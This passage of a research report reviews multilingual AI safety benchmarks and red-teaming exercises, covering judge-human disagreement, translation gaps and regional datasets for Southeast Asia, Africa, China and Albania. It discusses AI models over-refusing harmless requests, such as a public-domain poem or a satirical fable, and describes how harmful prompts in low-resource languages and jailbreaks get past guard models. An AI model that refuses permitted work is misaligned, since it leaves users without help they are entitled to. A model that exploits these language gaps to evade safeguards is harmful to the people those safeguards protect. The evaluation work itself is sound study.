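| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answers the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
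| Discrepancy rate | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| Share of unacceptable answers caught | 51% | 37% |

The judge's discrepancy rate on Model 2 was less than half its rate on Model 1, but it caught a smaller share of Model 2's unacceptable answers. With only 30 such answers, the difference in the share caught could be chance. A judge that accepted everything would have had a discrepancy rate of 7.5% on Model 2, because people rejected only 30 of its 400 answers. Anyone relying on the judge alone would have reported harmful-response rates of 10.3% for Model 1 and 2.8% for Model 2, instead of the 20.3% and 7.5% that human reviewers found. Both models' discrepancy rates are well below the overall Japanese figure of 18.9%, which also covers jailbreaking, the category with the most disagreements in every non-English language where the teams tested it.

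*RTP-LX*, by de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, found the same problem in a larger test of toxic text in 28 languages. Of the ten models it used as judges in 2024, Llama Guard matched human labels most often but ranked almost last when agreement was measured using a form of Cohen's kappa. The judges recognised violence and insults fairly well but often missed bias and subtler slights, and they agreed less with people in languages with fewer resources. These models are now outdated, but simple agreement has the same weakness as a measure for any model.

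The joint test's discrepancy rates may also be too low. In the Japanese data, people never accepted an answer that the judge had rejected. The judge may have been very cautious about rejecting answers, but the annotators could see its verdicts while they worked and may have followed them. The Korean team reported that the judge's output sometimes led a reviewer to reconsider.

The published rates may not all measure the same thing, either. The French team reported 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable, which would imply a discrepancy rate of 3% rather than 8.3%. It also found about 8% disagreement on whether an answer counted as a refusal, so the overall figure may include both kinds of disagreement.

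Some of the judge's errors depended on language and culture. It rejected a Farsi story about a man with an Afghan name who used illegal ammunition to defend his town, but accepted a similar English story about a man called Caleb. It also accepted a Farsi answer that advised a user to confront a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, whereas the English answer advised the user to avoid the neighbour and report the matter.

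### The Waste Land in Hong Kong and Canada

Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers but no standard written form. The Canadian team chose the Hong Kong variety, written in traditional characters, and adapted details such as celebrities' names to Hong Kong usage. They translated the 48 AnswerCarefully prompts from Japanese and 100 prompts on intellectual property from English. The machine translations often lapsed into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to revise them heavily.

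The Cantonese set therefore had no prompts on violent crime, non-violent crime or jailbreaking. The table shows how much this could affect the score of a model that is equally safe in every language. The acceptability rates are invented, but they follow the general pattern of the exercise, in which rates were highest for intellectual property and lowest for jailbreaking.

| Category | Full set | Cantonese set | Invented acceptability rate |
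|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | 0 | 55% |
| Privacy | 148 | 48 | 85% |
| Intellectual property | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| Violent crime | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| Total prompts | 699 | 148 | |
| Overall score | 73.5% | 88.4% | |

The missing prompts alone would raise the Cantonese score by 15 points, as much as the largest gap the testers found between English and any other language. According to the paper, the testers may have left languages with partial translations out of the headline figures, which would keep the missing prompts from affecting those figures. The Canadian team concluded that both models were reasonably safe in Cantonese and produced unacceptable answers about as often as in English, but this conclusion covers only privacy and intellectual property.

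The team wrote the prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the prompts no longer described anything wrong. One was about copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". Eliot died in 1965, and Canadian copyright in his work expired on 1 January 2016, so anyone in Canada may copy the whole poem.

In Britain, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the poem is protected until the end of 2035. A model that supplies the full text would fail a valid safety test in Britain but do nothing wrong in Canada, where refusing would mean turning down a harmless request. The same prompt would therefore test for safety in Britain and over-refusal in Canada.

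Setting the test in Hong Kong would not have fixed this prompt, because copyright there also lasts for 50 years after the author's death. Someone needed to check the prompt against the law of the place the test was meant to represent. The Canadian team recommended that future exercises consider regional context when choosing prompts, not only when translating them.

Invalid prompts can distort a score in either direction. If annotators follow the original label, they will reject a legal answer. If they follow local law, almost any answer will pass, which raises the acceptability rate without showing that the model is safe. The team doesn't say how many prompts were invalid. Each of the 148 prompts accounts for about 0.7 percentage points, so ten invalid ones could shift the rate by almost seven.

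Translation can also change what a prompt tests, even where the law is the same. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy". The Malay request sounded more innocent, and the model responded differently. MultiJail's translations contained similar mistakes. With the Cantonese copyright prompt, by contrast, the label could be wrong even if the translation was perfect.

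The Cantonese results were also a problem because neither model often answered fully in Cantonese. One model answered half the prompts entirely in English, 42% in Mandarin and 7% in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin. The other mostly used Mandarin or the mixture. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about the safety of Cantonese text.

The Cantonese annotator followed the guidelines strictly but doubted some of the results. One answer gave useful details on making fake videos of a public figure to spread false news, but passed because it included a disclaimer. On a prompt about tracing other people's digital art, neither model explained how to do anything illegal, but both failed because they didn't warn about the ethics. In other languages, people often rejected answers that gave a warning and then helped, so the same kind of answer could pass in Cantonese and fail in Japanese.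 This may be one reason the annotator and the judge seldom disagreed in Cantonese.

### When one person speaks for a language

One person labelled all the Farsi answers, and another labelled all the Telugu ones. With only one annotator per language, a tester can't separate a model's safety from the annotator's strictness. Suppose that in each of two languages, 80% of a model's answers are clearly acceptable, 10% are clearly unacceptable and 10% are borderline. A lenient annotator in one language would report 90% acceptability and a strict one in the other would report 80%, even though the model did equally well in both.

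Annotators in the joint test disagreed about whether answers were acceptable. A model gave similar answers in English and French to a prompt about disabling copyright protection. The French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, but the English annotator did not. English and Chinese annotators also disagreed about whether a model had failed when it accidentally repeated a password from the prompt. The four reviewers of the Korean answers often disagreed with one another, and the same reviewer sometimes labeled an answer differently on a second reading. The Korean team suggested using several grades instead of a choice between acceptable and unacceptable.

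Most differences between languages probably came from the models rather than the annotators. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different labels, the testers attributed over 80% of the cases to real differences in content. This is good evidence, though it came from the same small teams whose judgments were in question. Other causes could account for up to a fifth of the mismatches, which could matter because the total gap is only a few points.

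Larger groups of annotators disagree too. On *RTP-LX*, the average kappa between pairs of human annotators was 0.62. De Wynter and colleagues describe this as substantial agreement, but it is well short of 1, which would be perfect agreement. They gave all annotators a shared statement of values to use in doubtful cases. Such a statement makes labels more consistent, but it can also hide real cultural differences if annotators rely on it too readily.

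The DICES dataset, which Google researchers released in 2023, was designed to preserve such differences. It contains English conversations with a chatbot, each with dozens of separate safety ratings and the raters' age, gender and ethnicity, so users can compare groups of raters instead of seeing only the majority's verdict. One part has raters from both the United States and India. The joint test had too few people per language for a similar comparison, so it can't show whether younger and older Kenyans, or Telugu speakers of different religions, would have accepted the same answers.

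### Single runs and borrowed prompts

The published results come from one run per language. The testers repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese and found the results consistent enough, so random variation between runs was probably not the main weakness. They didn't check this for most of the other languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, where the models' answers were less coherent.

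Some comparisons are very fragile because they use few prompts. An automated check by the Japanese team rated 91.7% of one model's answers to AnswerCarefully as acceptable in Japanese and 89.6% in English. With 48 prompts, those percentages represent 44 and 43 acceptable answers, a difference of one.

Nearly all the prompts came from English or Japanese sources, and nobody wrote new ones about harms specific to Kenya or southern India, a gap that more runs would not fill. The Telugu versions of the Japanese prompts were translated from English translations, so any mistake in the English carried over. Some of the original prompts asked about people by name, and those names became hard to recognise in translation. The Farsi prompts used formal language, although people may write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is very different. The finding that other languages were within 10 to 15% of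 English therefore applies to a shared list of requests written mostly in other countries, not to local harms.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cites the gap the joint test found between the LLM judge and "human expert assessment" in Japanese and Telugu. This gap is a relevant warning about automated judges, but a single native speaker did the human assessment in Telugu, and the test had no category for chemical or biological weapons.

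### The network's later work

The network's next joint test covered AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages, including Hindi for the first time, with 156 tasks in each language. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks, which added some local knowledge, but Singapore still ran the main tests.

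The average pass rates were about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These are much lower than the acceptability rates in the earlier exercise, but a low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of harmful responses, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, on some tasks, by using a tool incorrectly. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only because one of the two models did better in it.

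One judge disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41%. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had the highest rates across most kinds of task. The rates were higher than in the earlier exercise, and Seah and colleagues say the increase appears to be general, though they warn that the two exercises are not directly comparable. They had also moved the judges' verdicts out of the main annotation sheet so that the verdicts would not influence annotators. Some of the increase may therefore be disagreement that the earlier procedure had concealed. Kiswahili's rate rose from 5% or less to one of the highest, but the tasks, models and judges had also changed, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the new procedure.

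Annotators still disagreed with one another. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Each result again came from a single run, and Seah and colleagues caution that a 2% difference is only about three tasks.

As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later joint test by the network, which changed its name in late 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Some members have continued with smaller projects. Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data during routine work. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists a challenge in which participants from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. The participants found inconsistent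 security and inadequate protection across languages.

The network now publishes guidance for evaluators. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends comparing an LLM judge with human labels on a representative sample, running each test item several times and reporting the uncertainty in the results. These recommendations address several weaknesses of the ten-language exercise, but the document mainly covers measuring what models can do and excludes tests of whether they refuse harmful requests. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

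## Regional benchmarks for local topics and dialects

The governments' ten-language test took nearly all its prompts from English and Japanese sources. Other researchers have built safety benchmarks around a single region, with prompts about its customs, politics and everyday speech. Most of their results are for guard models, which screen text for harm, and fewer are for chatbots' answers. The two kinds of result can support opposite conclusions, as they do in a benchmark for Southeast Asia.

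### Subject and language in Southeast Asia

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) covers Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, with English for comparison. Its 13,830 prompts fall into three subsets.

- The general subset has 600 prompts from three English safety sets. Native speakers edited machine translations of them into each language.
- For the "in-the-wild" subset, native speakers chose 1,338 local topics, such as festivals, public figures and taboos. They wrote harmless and harmful prompts on the same subjects, in both English and their own language.
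- The content-generation subset starts from things people should not do in a particular country. Its prompts ask for articles, posts or instructions that encourage them. Translators put the English prompts into the local language.

The local prompts also exist in English, so a tester can vary the language and the subject separately. The table shows average scores for guard models, calculated from the published results. The paper gives a total of 20 models, but its results list 24, including general chatbots that the researchers instructed to act as guards.

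| Subset | English | Southeast Asian languages | Share of prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 87.9 | 82.5 | 58% |
| In-the-wild | 94.5 | 88.4 | 50% |
| Content generation | 51.7 | 46.1 | 22% |

Changing the language lowers scores by five or six points in every subset, while moving from general prompts to content generation lowers them by about 36. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that guard models handle local names and places but lack deeper knowledge of local norms.

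The scoring method exaggerates the second gap. The score, AUPRC, summarises what share of flagged prompts are actually harmful as the guard is set to catch more of the harmful ones. A perfect guard scores 100, but one that guesses scores about the same as the percentage of prompts that are harmful, which is 58 on the general subset and 22 on content generation.

Disputed prompts matter even more. Four annotators labelled each content-generation prompt as safe, sensitive or harmful. Just over half of the prompts were classed as sensitive, either because most annotators chose that label or because no label had a majority. Annotators disagreed, for example, about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was acceptable. Guard models have no middle category, so the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe. A guard model that flags them loses points for false alarms, even if it catches every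 harmful prompt.

The next table gives results in the local languages for Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta.

| Language | General | In-the-wild | Content generation | Content generation without sensitive prompts | Harmful share of content generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 85.7 | 94.8 | 6.5 | 42.9 | 4% |
| Indonesian | 91.6 | 98.5 | 44.6 | 75.5 | 16% |
| Malay | 91.2 | 96.9 | 39.5 | 87.7 | 21% |
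| Tagalog | 90.0 | 98.1 | 67.8 | 87.8 | 40% |
| Tamil | 90.6 | 94.6 | 31.1 | 87.7 | 20% |
| Thai | 91.6 | 90.6 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 35% |
| Vietnamese | 92.1 | 96.5 | 58.7 | 83.0 | 20% |

Leaving out the sensitive prompts recovers most of the loss in every language except Burmese, where only eight of the 215 prompts were harmful. For Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, the average score over the seven languages rises from 64.2 to 87.3, almost exactly its general score of 87.5. Tasawong and colleagues give the version without sensitive prompts little weight because they see disputed cases as the main challenge of cultural safety. That view is reasonable, but the low scores mostly reflect trouble with material that local people also disagree about, and much less a failure to recognise clear local harm.

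### How much harm the guard catches

The high in-the-wild scores are misleading in the other direction. AUPRC measures how well a guard ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but a guard in use has to draw a line somewhere. The share of harmful prompts it catches at its default setting follows from two published figures, the F1 score (F) and the false-alarm rate (a):

share caught = F × (1 + a × N/P) / (2 − F)

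where N is the number of harmless prompts and P the number of harmful ones. For Llama Guard 3 on the Thai in-the-wild prompts, where N and P are equal, this gives 0.521 × 1.014 / 1.479, or 36%. On the general prompts in Thai it caught 71%. It caught a smaller share of the in-the-wild prompts than of the general ones in all seven languages, even though its ranking score was usually higher.

Llama Guard 3 caught only 32% of the harmful prompts on Thai topics even when they were in English, so the Thai language was not the obstacle. On Burmese topics, it caught 75% in English and 48% in Burmese, so the language caused most of that problem. A developer would need to fix these two weaknesses in different ways, and a regional average would hide both.

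The Thai figure also depends on what the writers considered harmful, which under their instructions included anything taboo in their country. The published examples that Llama Guard 3 let through include a request to mock a Bangkok museum as creepy and a question about how to scold subordinates rudely. Many people elsewhere would expect a chatbot to help with both. If the Thai writers chose milder harms than the Filipino writers, the guard would score worse on Thai topics even if it had equal knowledge of both countries.

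Telling a guard model to consider local norms helped only when the model was already trained for the region. With such an instruction, SEA-LION, a version of Gemma trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, gained 7.3 points on content-generation prompts in the local languages, while GPT-4o lost 1.5 points.

### What the chatbots answered

Tasawong and colleagues also tested chatbots' own answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automated judge labelled safe.

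| Model | General, English | General, local languages | In-the-wild, English | In-the-wild, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 86.7 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.4 | 97.2 | 92.2 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 70.9 |

Guard models had their best ranking scores on the in-the-wild prompts, which also produced the least safe answers. GPT-4.1's safety score was almost unchanged when the general prompts were in languages other than English, but it fell by about 12 points in English when the prompts covered local topics. These percentages include answers to harmless prompts, so the rate of harmful responses to harmful prompts alone is probably higher than they suggest.

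Part of the pattern may come from the use of three different judges. Llama Guard 3 judged the general answers, PolyGuard judged the English answers on cultural topics, and Gemma 3 judged the local-language answers on those topics. The judge therefore changes in every comparison between general and cultural topics, and in the comparison between English and local languages on cultural topics. The fall for GPT-4.1 is large enough to take seriously, but determining how much of it is real would require using the same judge for all the answers and having native speakers check its judgments.

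### Singlish and the languages around it

SEA-SafeguardBench includes one variety of each language. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes RabakBench, which starts from Singlish, the everyday speech that scored well for dialect in Mustafa and Wu's audit.

The researchers, most of them from Singapore's government technology agency, collected harmful and harmless comments from local web forums and used templates to turn some of them into requests. They also used two language models to test five existing guards. One model wrote Singlish prompts, and the other looked for prompts a guard had misjudged. A person then removed any that made no sense. This produced 1,341 examples.

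Six Singlish speakers labelled 50 examples. The three language models whose labels agreed best with theirs then labelled the whole set by majority vote. The models' agreement with the human consensus (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.68 and 0.72, which is good for such a subjective task, but 50 examples are few for checking six categories of harm.

Language professionals agreed on 20 model translations for each of Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and GPT-4o mini used them as examples when it translated the rest. Ordinary translation tools tend to soften insults or misread slang. The translations kept the labels of the Singlish originals without a new vote, so an insult that lost its force in Tamil would still count as harmful.

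Chua and colleagues then tested 13 guard models but did not test chatbots' answers. The table shows some of the F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful text a model flagged with the share of its flags that were correct.

| Guard model | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
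| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

Chua and colleagues contrast WildGuard's average of 47.3 with its score of 86.1 on English benchmarks. Most of the drop comes from Malay and Tamil, while on Singlish WildGuard lost only about seven points. Qwen3Guard, the best guard overall, did worst on Singlish, so a model with strong support for standard languages can still be weaker on the local mixture.

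All these scores look better than they are. Since 76.6% of the examples are harmful, a guard that flagged everything would score 2 × 0.766 / 1.766, or 86.7, higher than the average score of any of the 13 guards. Such a guard would be useless in Singapore, where people express frustration by talking about jumping onto the metro track, a phrase most guards flag as a sign of self-harm. The published margins of error are also far too small. Most are under a tenth of a point, but with 1,341 examples, chance in which examples were chosen should produce a margin of two or three points.

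The five guards that the researchers searched for weaknesses may also be at a disadvantage, since some prompts are in the set because one of those guards got them wrong. Tasawong and colleagues object that forum comments are mostly people talking to one another, which is a poor match for requests to a chatbot. RabakBench also has no standard English version, so it can't be used to tell how much of a guard's difficulty comes from Singlish grammar and slang rather than Singaporean subjects.

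### Why dialects are harder to sample

A tester who wants Thai prompts can hire Thai writers and check the prompts against standard Thai, but dialects often have no standard spelling. If each word in a five-word phrase has three common spellings, people can write the phrase in 243 ways (3⁵), and a safety filter that recognises one may miss the others. The same problem arose with Hong Kong Cantonese in the governments' test.

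Mixed speech adds a second difficulty because the amount of mixing varies by speaker. One Singlish speaker may add a single Malay word to an English sentence, while another may mix three languages in every clause. Benchmark designers have to decide how much mixing to include, usually without records of how people in a given place write to chatbots.

Trained annotators are also scarce, and those researchers can find tend to have similar backgrounds. Tasawong and colleagues left out Brunei, Cambodia, East Timor and Laos because they could not find anyone who met their requirements. All 50 annotators they hired were students at a leading university who had passed an English test. They can check translations carefully but are unlikely to write like farmers or market traders.

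Quality control can remove variety. In early trials, Tasawong and colleagues gave everyone the same machine translation to edit because they expected translations from scratch to vary. The final versions were nearly identical. This approach makes sense for comparing languages, but the differences it avoids include the regional wording that a dialect test needs.

A dataset labelled "Spanish" may contain only the Spanish of Madrid or Mexico City, so the label can hide missing dialects. *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries* (2025) argues that AI developers need at least five localised versions of Spanish, including an Andean one and the Rioplatense variety of Argentina and Uruguay. Its reasons are largely commercial, but safety testers face the same variety. For *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues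 collected 4,789 stereotypes from 83 people across 15 countries, an average of only five or six contributors per country. Prompt writers could use these stereotypes as raw material, though they are not themselves harmful requests.

### Changing only the local detail

*LatAm-RT* contains 284 prompts in Latin American Spanish that cover four risk domains, including fraud and political harm. Local detail is an experimental variable, with prompts written at three levels of increasing cultural specificity.

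For example, a hypothetical fraud prompt could have three versions, all in Spanish and with the same intended harm. The first asks in neutral wording for a misleading rental advert, the second sets the advert in Buenos Aires, and the third adds Argentine wording and local payment habits. If a model refuses the first version but answers the third, the local detail made the difference. If it answers all three, it is weak on rental fraud in general, and adding Argentine training data would address the wrong problem.

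The set is small for this purpose. An even split would put about 95 prompts at each level. If a model gave harmful answers to 10% of the prompts at one level and 20% at another, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten points, as large as the difference. Comparing matched versions of each request would narrow the margin, but the 284 prompts can't all belong to complete triplets because 284 is not divisible by three. Splitting the prompts by risk domain as well would leave about 24 in each group, and a model that gave no harmful answers to 24 prompts could still have a true harmful-answer rate of 12%.

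### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with local languages, is the country's most widely used language for everyday communication. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots answer harmful prompts in Pidgin and Yoruba. They wrote 228 English prompts about Nigerian situations, adapted another 172 from existing sets by changing details such as institutions and ethnic groups, and translated all 400 into both languages. Two native speakers per language judged each answer from six models, most of which date from 2024.

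The annotators scored harm and comprehension separately, which most tests do not do. Refusal rates reached 69% in English but fell as low as zero in Yoruba, because the models often did not understand what the user wanted. Aya 101, which Cohere trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts. GPT-4o Mini's harmful-response rate was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. In Pidgin, the cultural stereotypes category had the highest harmful-response rate, at 44%.

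Training a model to understand a language such as Yoruba better could make it more dangerous in that language. Suppose a model understands 28% of the prompts in a language and gives harmful answers to half of those it understands, for a harmful-response rate of 14%. If its successor understands 90% and still gives harmful answers to half of those, the rate rises to 45%.

The Pidgin prompts are still translations from English, even where the subject is Nigerian. Other projects have collected local material more directly. According to Anyanwu and colleagues, the Amplify Initiative gathered 8,091 prompts from 155 experts in seven languages, including Pidgin, but did not test models with them. UbuntuGuard covers ten African languages and tests whether models apply a written policy. One model's F1 score on it fell from 36.9 in English to 1.4.

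### AfriGuard

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) identifies two shortcomings in earlier African-language datasets. Translated sets such as MultiJail lack local content. Sets with local content, including UbuntuGuard and TukaBench, typically have only a few hundred items per language, too few to cover many kinds of harm or to train a model.

AfriGuard has about 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Its ten categories of harm draw on existing lists, African policy papers and meetings with two experts. xAI's Grok 3 drafted country-specific scenarios in English, with two harmless and two harmful prompts for each. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the prompts and corrected machine translations. They rated at least 98% of the scenarios plausible in nine languages, but only 85% in Wolof.

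AfriGuard is large and closely checked, but people did not write its prompts from scratch. The researchers generated scenarios by country group, and Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba share one group while Amharic and Oromo share another. The matching counts suggest that languages in the same group use the same scenarios, which would mean there are about 3,500 different scenarios instead of 5,000. The Swahili scenarios span Kenya, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but the listed annotator team represents Kenya. AfriGuard does not test dialects within its ten languages separately.

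AfriGuard's labels are unusually consistent. The average kappa for safe and unsafe labels was 0.985, and annotators in four languages agreed on every prompt. This is partly because annotators with lower agreement reviewed their labels, and partly because Grok was instructed to produce clearly benign and highly dangerous prompts. Southeast Asian annotators disagreed so often because their benchmark included disputed prompts between these extremes, which AfriGuard largely avoids.

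Even on these clear cases, nearly half the guard models scored 53.1 or lower in the African languages, where random guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while other guards flagged too many harmless ones. General chatbots did better when asked to classify the same prompts. The researchers also trained a 270-million-parameter guard that was competitive with models up to 30 times larger. However, its training and test prompts came from the same process, which probably helped it.

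GPT-5.6 Sol judged the chatbots' own answers. The table shows its scores out of 100 for handling safety and for language quality.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
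| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna was nearly as safe in the African languages as in English, so a large gap is no longer inevitable. However, the judge that labeled its responses came from the same company. Reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with at least 87% of the judge's labels, but they could see those labels, as could the annotators in the governments' test.

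Azime and colleagues gave no credit for answers that avoided harm only because they were incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language. Many of these would have counted as safe under the usual scoring. Llama 3.1's safety score of 32 therefore does not mean that 68% of its answers were harmful.

AfriqueQwen3.5, a model adapted to African languages, scored 90.6 at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, the highest of any open model, but its own answers scored 55.1 for safety. It usually classified harmful requests correctly but often failed to respond properly when a user made the same requests.

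## Gaps in content domains and risk types

A prompt set can be fluently written and full of local knowledge but still leave out whole subjects. One of the most carefully made Chinese sets covers only four domains, even though Chinese is the second most studied language in safety research. Neglect of the language therefore doesn't fully explain such gaps.

### A Chinese benchmark with underground slang

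*Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) introduced ChiSafe-PAS, a set of 1,897 Chinese prompts about self-harm and violence, drugs and other illicit trade, fraud, and satire. A native Mandarin speaker who knows Chinese social media well wrote every prompt by hand. Some use *heihua*, underground slang that means little to outsiders. Translating English prompts would not produce this slang, and Zaghouani and colleagues say language models struggle to write it realistically.

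This dataset labels the response a model should give, whereas most label prompts only as harmful or harmless. Annotators choose the label by asking questions in a fixed order. If the prompt asks for specific information that would enable harm, the model should refuse. If it expresses distress without asking for such information, the model should acknowledge the feeling and point to support, a response the researchers call a safe redirect. If it only resembles something harmful, the model should respond helpfully. For example, refusing would count as a mistake when a user describes punching a pillow to relieve stress and asks whether others do the same.

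| Domain | Prompts | Annotated | Refuse | Safe redirect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and violence | 500 | 147 | 40 | 31 | 76 |
| Drugs and illicit trade | 501 | 501 | 501 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 499 | 499 | 303 | 159 | 37 |
| Satire | 397 | 397 | 0 | 397 | 0 |
| Total | 1,897 | 1,544 | 844 | 587 | 113 |

The three labels are an improvement, but two domains use only one of them. A model could be right 83% of the time (1,277 of 1,544) by identifying only the domain and choosing its most common label. The drug domain has no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to test whether a model refuses ordinary questions about medicines.

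The satire label is also debatable. These prompts use emoji and metaphor to comment on public affairs, and one asks for a fable about recent political events without real names. Zaghouani and colleagues say satire is not harmful but want models to redirect the user instead of engaging directly. A model that wrote the fable would fail by this standard, although many people would consider writing it ordinary help.

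### What the careful work left out

All the prompts reflect the knowledge of one person, an undergraduate studying communication. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that this person may not know the slang of other regions, generations or platforms.

The set is weakest on self-harm, where mistakes could be most serious. When the researchers released it, 353 of the 500 self-harm prompts still lacked complete labels. Self-harm makes up 26% of all the prompts but under 10% of those ready for testing. Only 40 of the fully labeled self-harm prompts call for a refusal. A model that gave no harmful answers to those 40 could still have a true harmful-response rate of about 7% on similar prompts.

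It is also impossible to calculate Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, because it requires two people to label the same prompts independently. Here, one person labeled the prompts and a lead annotator with more research experience reviewed those decisions. The review can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show how often another Mandarin speaker would have chosen differently.

Zaghouani and colleagues' dataset does not cover hate speech or disinformation, which they list as future work. They also tested no models, so the dataset does not yet provide evidence for or against their opening claim that safety systems that work in English fail in Chinese.

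### How the list determines what testers find

Testers rarely find harms that they did not set out to test for. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for known risks that their designers had defined in advance. Another 33 searched for new forms of risks that researchers already understood. Only 72 of the 210 stated which risks they left out, so readers of the others have to identify the gaps themselves.

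Safety datasets cover even well-known harms unevenly. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorted ten older datasets into 44 categories and found many prompts about fraud and breaking into computer systems, but few about self-harm or violations of privacy. It then built a set of 440 prompts, ten per category, many of them newly written because the older datasets didn't contain enough. Ten prompts are still very few for measuring a single category, since a model that passes all ten could have a true failure rate of 26%.

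A dataset with more categories does not necessarily cover more kinds of harm. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, found considerable overlap between some of the 44 categories it examined, such as system intrusion and writing malware. If two categories describe much the same harm, an average over categories counts that harm almost twice.

*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts of five open benchmarks by meaning and found six main clusters of harm. GretelAI's set concentrated on privacy, while WildGuardMix emphasised self-harm. A model with weak privacy safeguards could therefore do badly on GretelAI's set and well on WildGuardMix.

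Categories can also come from everyday life instead of lists of crimes. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) describes 2,951 Albanian prompts written by native speakers, in 11 categories. These include 200 prompts about unsafe family situations, such as coercive control, and 260 about education, including cheating and extreme academic pressure. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, has no separate category for either.

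However, neither subject is unique to Albania, and the researchers based their categories on risks already recognised in the safety literature. They tested no models, so they could not show whether models handle these subjects worse than others. They also name local harms as a gap, because people often express them in slang or in the Gheg and Tosk dialects, while the prompts are in Standard Albanian.

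The instructions may have narrowed the set further. Every prompt had to fit clearly into one category, and a reviewer removed ambiguous ones. A prompt about a father pressuring his daughter to carry drugs might have been excluded because it belongs under both family and illegal acts. This rule makes results for each category easier to interpret, but real harms often fall into more than one category.

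### One harm under two lists

AILuminate uses the same twelve hazard categories everywhere. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, privacy, defamation and hate. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context, and testers can leave them out where they don't matter.

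Ghosh and colleagues wanted a simple standard that companies and governments in many countries could adopt, but their standard contains choices that people in some countries would dispute. For example, an answer can be acceptable under it even if the answer demeans people for their political affiliation or spreads damaging falsehoods about someone who died at least 25 years ago.

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took its categories from 17 laws, bills, guidelines and policy documents about AI. The set covers 13 language settings, counting French in France and Canada separately. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document in its original language and grouped them into categories. Language models also wrote the prompts and labelled them.

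| | AILuminate | BabelSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the categories | Consensus of a working group | Regional AI policy documents |
| Number of categories | 12 everywhere | From 6 in Turkish to 29 in Chinese |
| Size | 24,000 prompts in two sets | About 51,000 prompts and answers |
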